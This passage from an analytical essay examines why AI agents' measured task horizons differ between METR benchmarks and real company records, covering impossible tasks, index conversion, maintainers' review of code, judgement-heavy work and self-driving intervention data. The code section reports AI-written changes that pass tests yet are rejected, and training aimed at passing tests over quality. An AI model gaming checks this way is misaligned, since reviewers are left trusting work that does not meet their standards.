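An addendum to Naam's post covers three objections, one of which is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data don't contain, or for a change that needs permissions the agent lacks. METR tries to remove such tasks, but a company's records include them.

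Impossible tasks cap the success rate, and a cap just above 80% greatly shortens the measured 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a system has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The table shows how much shorter the measured horizons become if β is 0.6 on the possible tasks.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of | 50% horizon is shorter by a factor of |
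|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |
| 20% or more | no 80% horizon | at least 1.7 |

If 19% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, that alone would explain almost all of the 33-fold gap at 80% success, but only part of the gap at 50%. A benchmark 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 26 to 40 hours, which is 11 to 18 times the 50% horizons calculated from OpenAI's bands. Impossible tasks would explain a factor of 1.7, leaving a factor of 6 to 10. This is within the 5-to-18-fold difference between METR's contractors and experienced maintainers, so the two explanations together could account for the gap at both success levels. Nobody has published the share of impossible tasks, so this shows only that the gap could arise without AI systems being much worse at real work than at METR's tasks.

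Impossible tasks affect the doubling time only if their share changes over time. If the share rose from 10% to 15% between June and October because researchers became more ambitious, the 80% horizon would lose 1.2 doublings, which is more than four months of progress at four months per doubling. The 50% horizon would lose only 0.2 doublings. The flattening in OpenAI's figures has this pattern, although random errors in the 13% or 35% figures could also produce it.

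Another objection is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. In the earlier comparison of seven AI systems, the conversion from index points to hours was off by about a factor of two at most. The error may be larger for recent systems, which are far beyond the data behind the formula, and 26.7 hours looks too long by a factor of three or four. An error of that size would still leave most of the 33-fold gap. It matters more for the claim that the gap is widening, because if the conversion overstated growth by one doubling between June and October, an unchanged gap would appear to double.

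The last objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why the best system's benchmark horizon is four times that of the matching systems, but not why OpenAI's systems have such different horizons on benchmarks and at work. Naam says he uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released enough detail. The evidence that might settle the matter is probably in the material Anthropic had METR redact.

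Anthropic has published one figure that looks comparable. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure weights tasks by human working time. On the log-odds scale, that is a gain of more than 3.5 in six months, over three times OpenAI's gain in seven. But the figure is a share of all work, not a success rate on work that people chose to delegate. The share could rise sharply just because staff began delegating tasks that Claude could already do. Claude also supplied some of the ratings.

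### Code that passes its tests

Success in a company's records can also differ from success on a benchmark because a person judges the first and a program judges the second. METR studied this difference in March 2026 using SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects. An AI system writes a change to the code, and the benchmark counts it as correct if the project's tests pass. Project maintainers, who have to work with the code afterwards, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed, for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary.

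Suppose maintainers accept half the changes that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task. A system that passes on 70% of tasks would then produce acceptable code on 35%. It would have no 50% horizon by the maintainers' standard, since even a perfect test score would give only 50%. The fairest comparison would be with changes written by people, because maintainers send some of those back too.

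The doubling time needn't change if we count the changes maintainers would accept instead of those that pass the tests. If maintainers accept half of the changes that pass, the task length at which 50% pass is also the length at which 25% are acceptable, so the two lengths double together as long as that share stays at half. The 25% acceptance length grows faster than the 50% test-passing length if newer systems write tidier code, and more slowly if companies train hard on passing tests and neglect tidiness.

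An analyst could still get the wrong rate by using the benchmark's slope, β, for real use. If the share of one-hour tasks that pass rises from 50% to 73%, that is 1.7 doublings at a β of 0.6, which take 6.7 months at four months per doubling. If maintainers accept half of the passing work, the acceptable share rises from 25% to 36.5%, a gain of 0.55 in log-odds. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 0.9 doublings and a doubling time of 7.3 months. The true doubling time is still four months, but the maintainers' standard has flattened the curve, so a β of 0.6 is too steep. If many of the tasks in OpenAI's records are impossible, using a β of 0.6 there would also make progress look slower than it was.

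METR also reports on its measurements page that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of a program checking the result. Neither finding gives a growth rate. To estimate one, METR would need people to judge the work of several generations of AI systems by the same standard.

### Work that needs judgement

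Some research tasks have no tests to pass. One is designing evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the AI systems' work useful. Another, described in Newsroom America, is scoring philosophical arguments, which AI systems did worse than people.

Zero successes can't give a doubling time, because the log-odds of a zero success rate are minus infinity. They also don't show that the true success rate is close to zero. If METR's staff had judged 20 independent designs, a true rate of 14% would produce no useful ones about 5% of the time. A pass-or-fail standard also hides improvement below the threshold, and the newest systems came closer to it than those of a year earlier. Grades on a scale would show progress sooner, but converting them to hours would require knowing how long people take to produce work of each grade.

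The argument task at least allows a comparison with human performance, so one could measure how much of the gap between AI systems and humans closes each year, as *TasteVal* did for predicting experiments. But that measure doesn't give a doubling time, so it can't be compared directly with METR's four-month doubling time.

Progress on such work may be slower, because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success and a good research direction may take months to show results. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in programming and maths may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see AI systems fall short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

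OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness, but also some signs of change. In interviews for the November post, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". The Rundown AI reports that they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of AI in coming up with ideas. These are impressions from a company with an interest in the subject, and they don't show whether capability is doubling quickly or slowly.

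### The record from self-driving cars

Drivers have supervised AI systems on public roads for years, so self-driving has the longest deployment record to compare with a benchmark trend. METR included it in its 2025 comparison of fields, using the distance Tesla's cars travel between driver interventions. The resulting horizon doubled about every 20 months, or grew 1.5-fold a year, while the horizon for software has recently grown about eightfold a year.

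Distance between interventions converts easily to a horizon. If every mile carries the same risk of an intervention, and the average distance between them is M, the chance of driving d miles without one is

P(d) = e^(−d/M).

Setting this to 50% gives d = M × ln 2, or 0.69 M. At 80% the distance is 0.22 M. If a car averages 100 miles between interventions, it has a 50% chance of completing a 69-mile trip unaided and an 80% chance of completing a 22-mile one. Near the 50% point this curve has a β of about 0.96, which is the source of the earlier β of roughly 1. Doubling M doubles the distance at every success rate, so the doubling time doesn't depend on β or the chosen success rate.

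Such growth can feel slow to a passenger because reliable trips require a long average distance between interventions. To complete 99% of 20-mile trips unaided, a car needs to average about 2,000 miles between interventions. Increasing that average from 100 miles takes 4.3 doublings, which is more than seven years at 20 months per doubling and about a year and a half at 4 months.

Tesla's record has the same selection problem as OpenAI's. Drivers decide where to switch the system on, and they may use it on harder roads as they come to trust it. Suppose drivers intervene 0.5 times per 100 miles on motorways and 4 times in cities, and a fifth of the driving is in cities. The average distance between interventions is then 83 miles. If both rates halve over the next year but the share of city driving rises to two-fifths, the average distance rises only 26%, to 105 miles, and a true doubling time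 of 12 months looks like about 36 months.

Drivers also differ in when they step in. A nervous driver takes over before a junction that the car would have handled, while a confident one waits. If drivers become more relaxed over the years, the distance between interventions grows even if the software doesn't improve. A researcher who stops checking an agent's work would raise its measured unassisted success rate in the same way.

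The 20-month figure for driving is a poor guide to the general rate for real work. Driving relies on specialised systems that have to react within fractions of a second, with physical danger if they fail, while coding agents can run a program, read the error message and try again. The gap between 20 months and 4 could come from the difference in field as well as from real use, and METR has no benchmark of driving tasks that would separate the two effects. OpenAI's records are a better comparison in this respect because, like METR's tasks, they consist largely of software and research work.

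Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares how often its cars and human drivers are in injury crashes over the same number of miles. That comparison measures whether the service is safer than a human driver, not how far the car can go before it needs help. A car that stops and waits for instructions whenever it meets a situation it can't handle could have an excellent crash record but a short horizon. Its crash rate could also improve without any change in how often it got stuck, because the company kept it off difficult roads or because it learned to avoid other drivers' mistakes. To compare Waymo's progress with Tesla's, one would need the distance Waymo's cars travel between requests for human help, on the same kinds of road each year.
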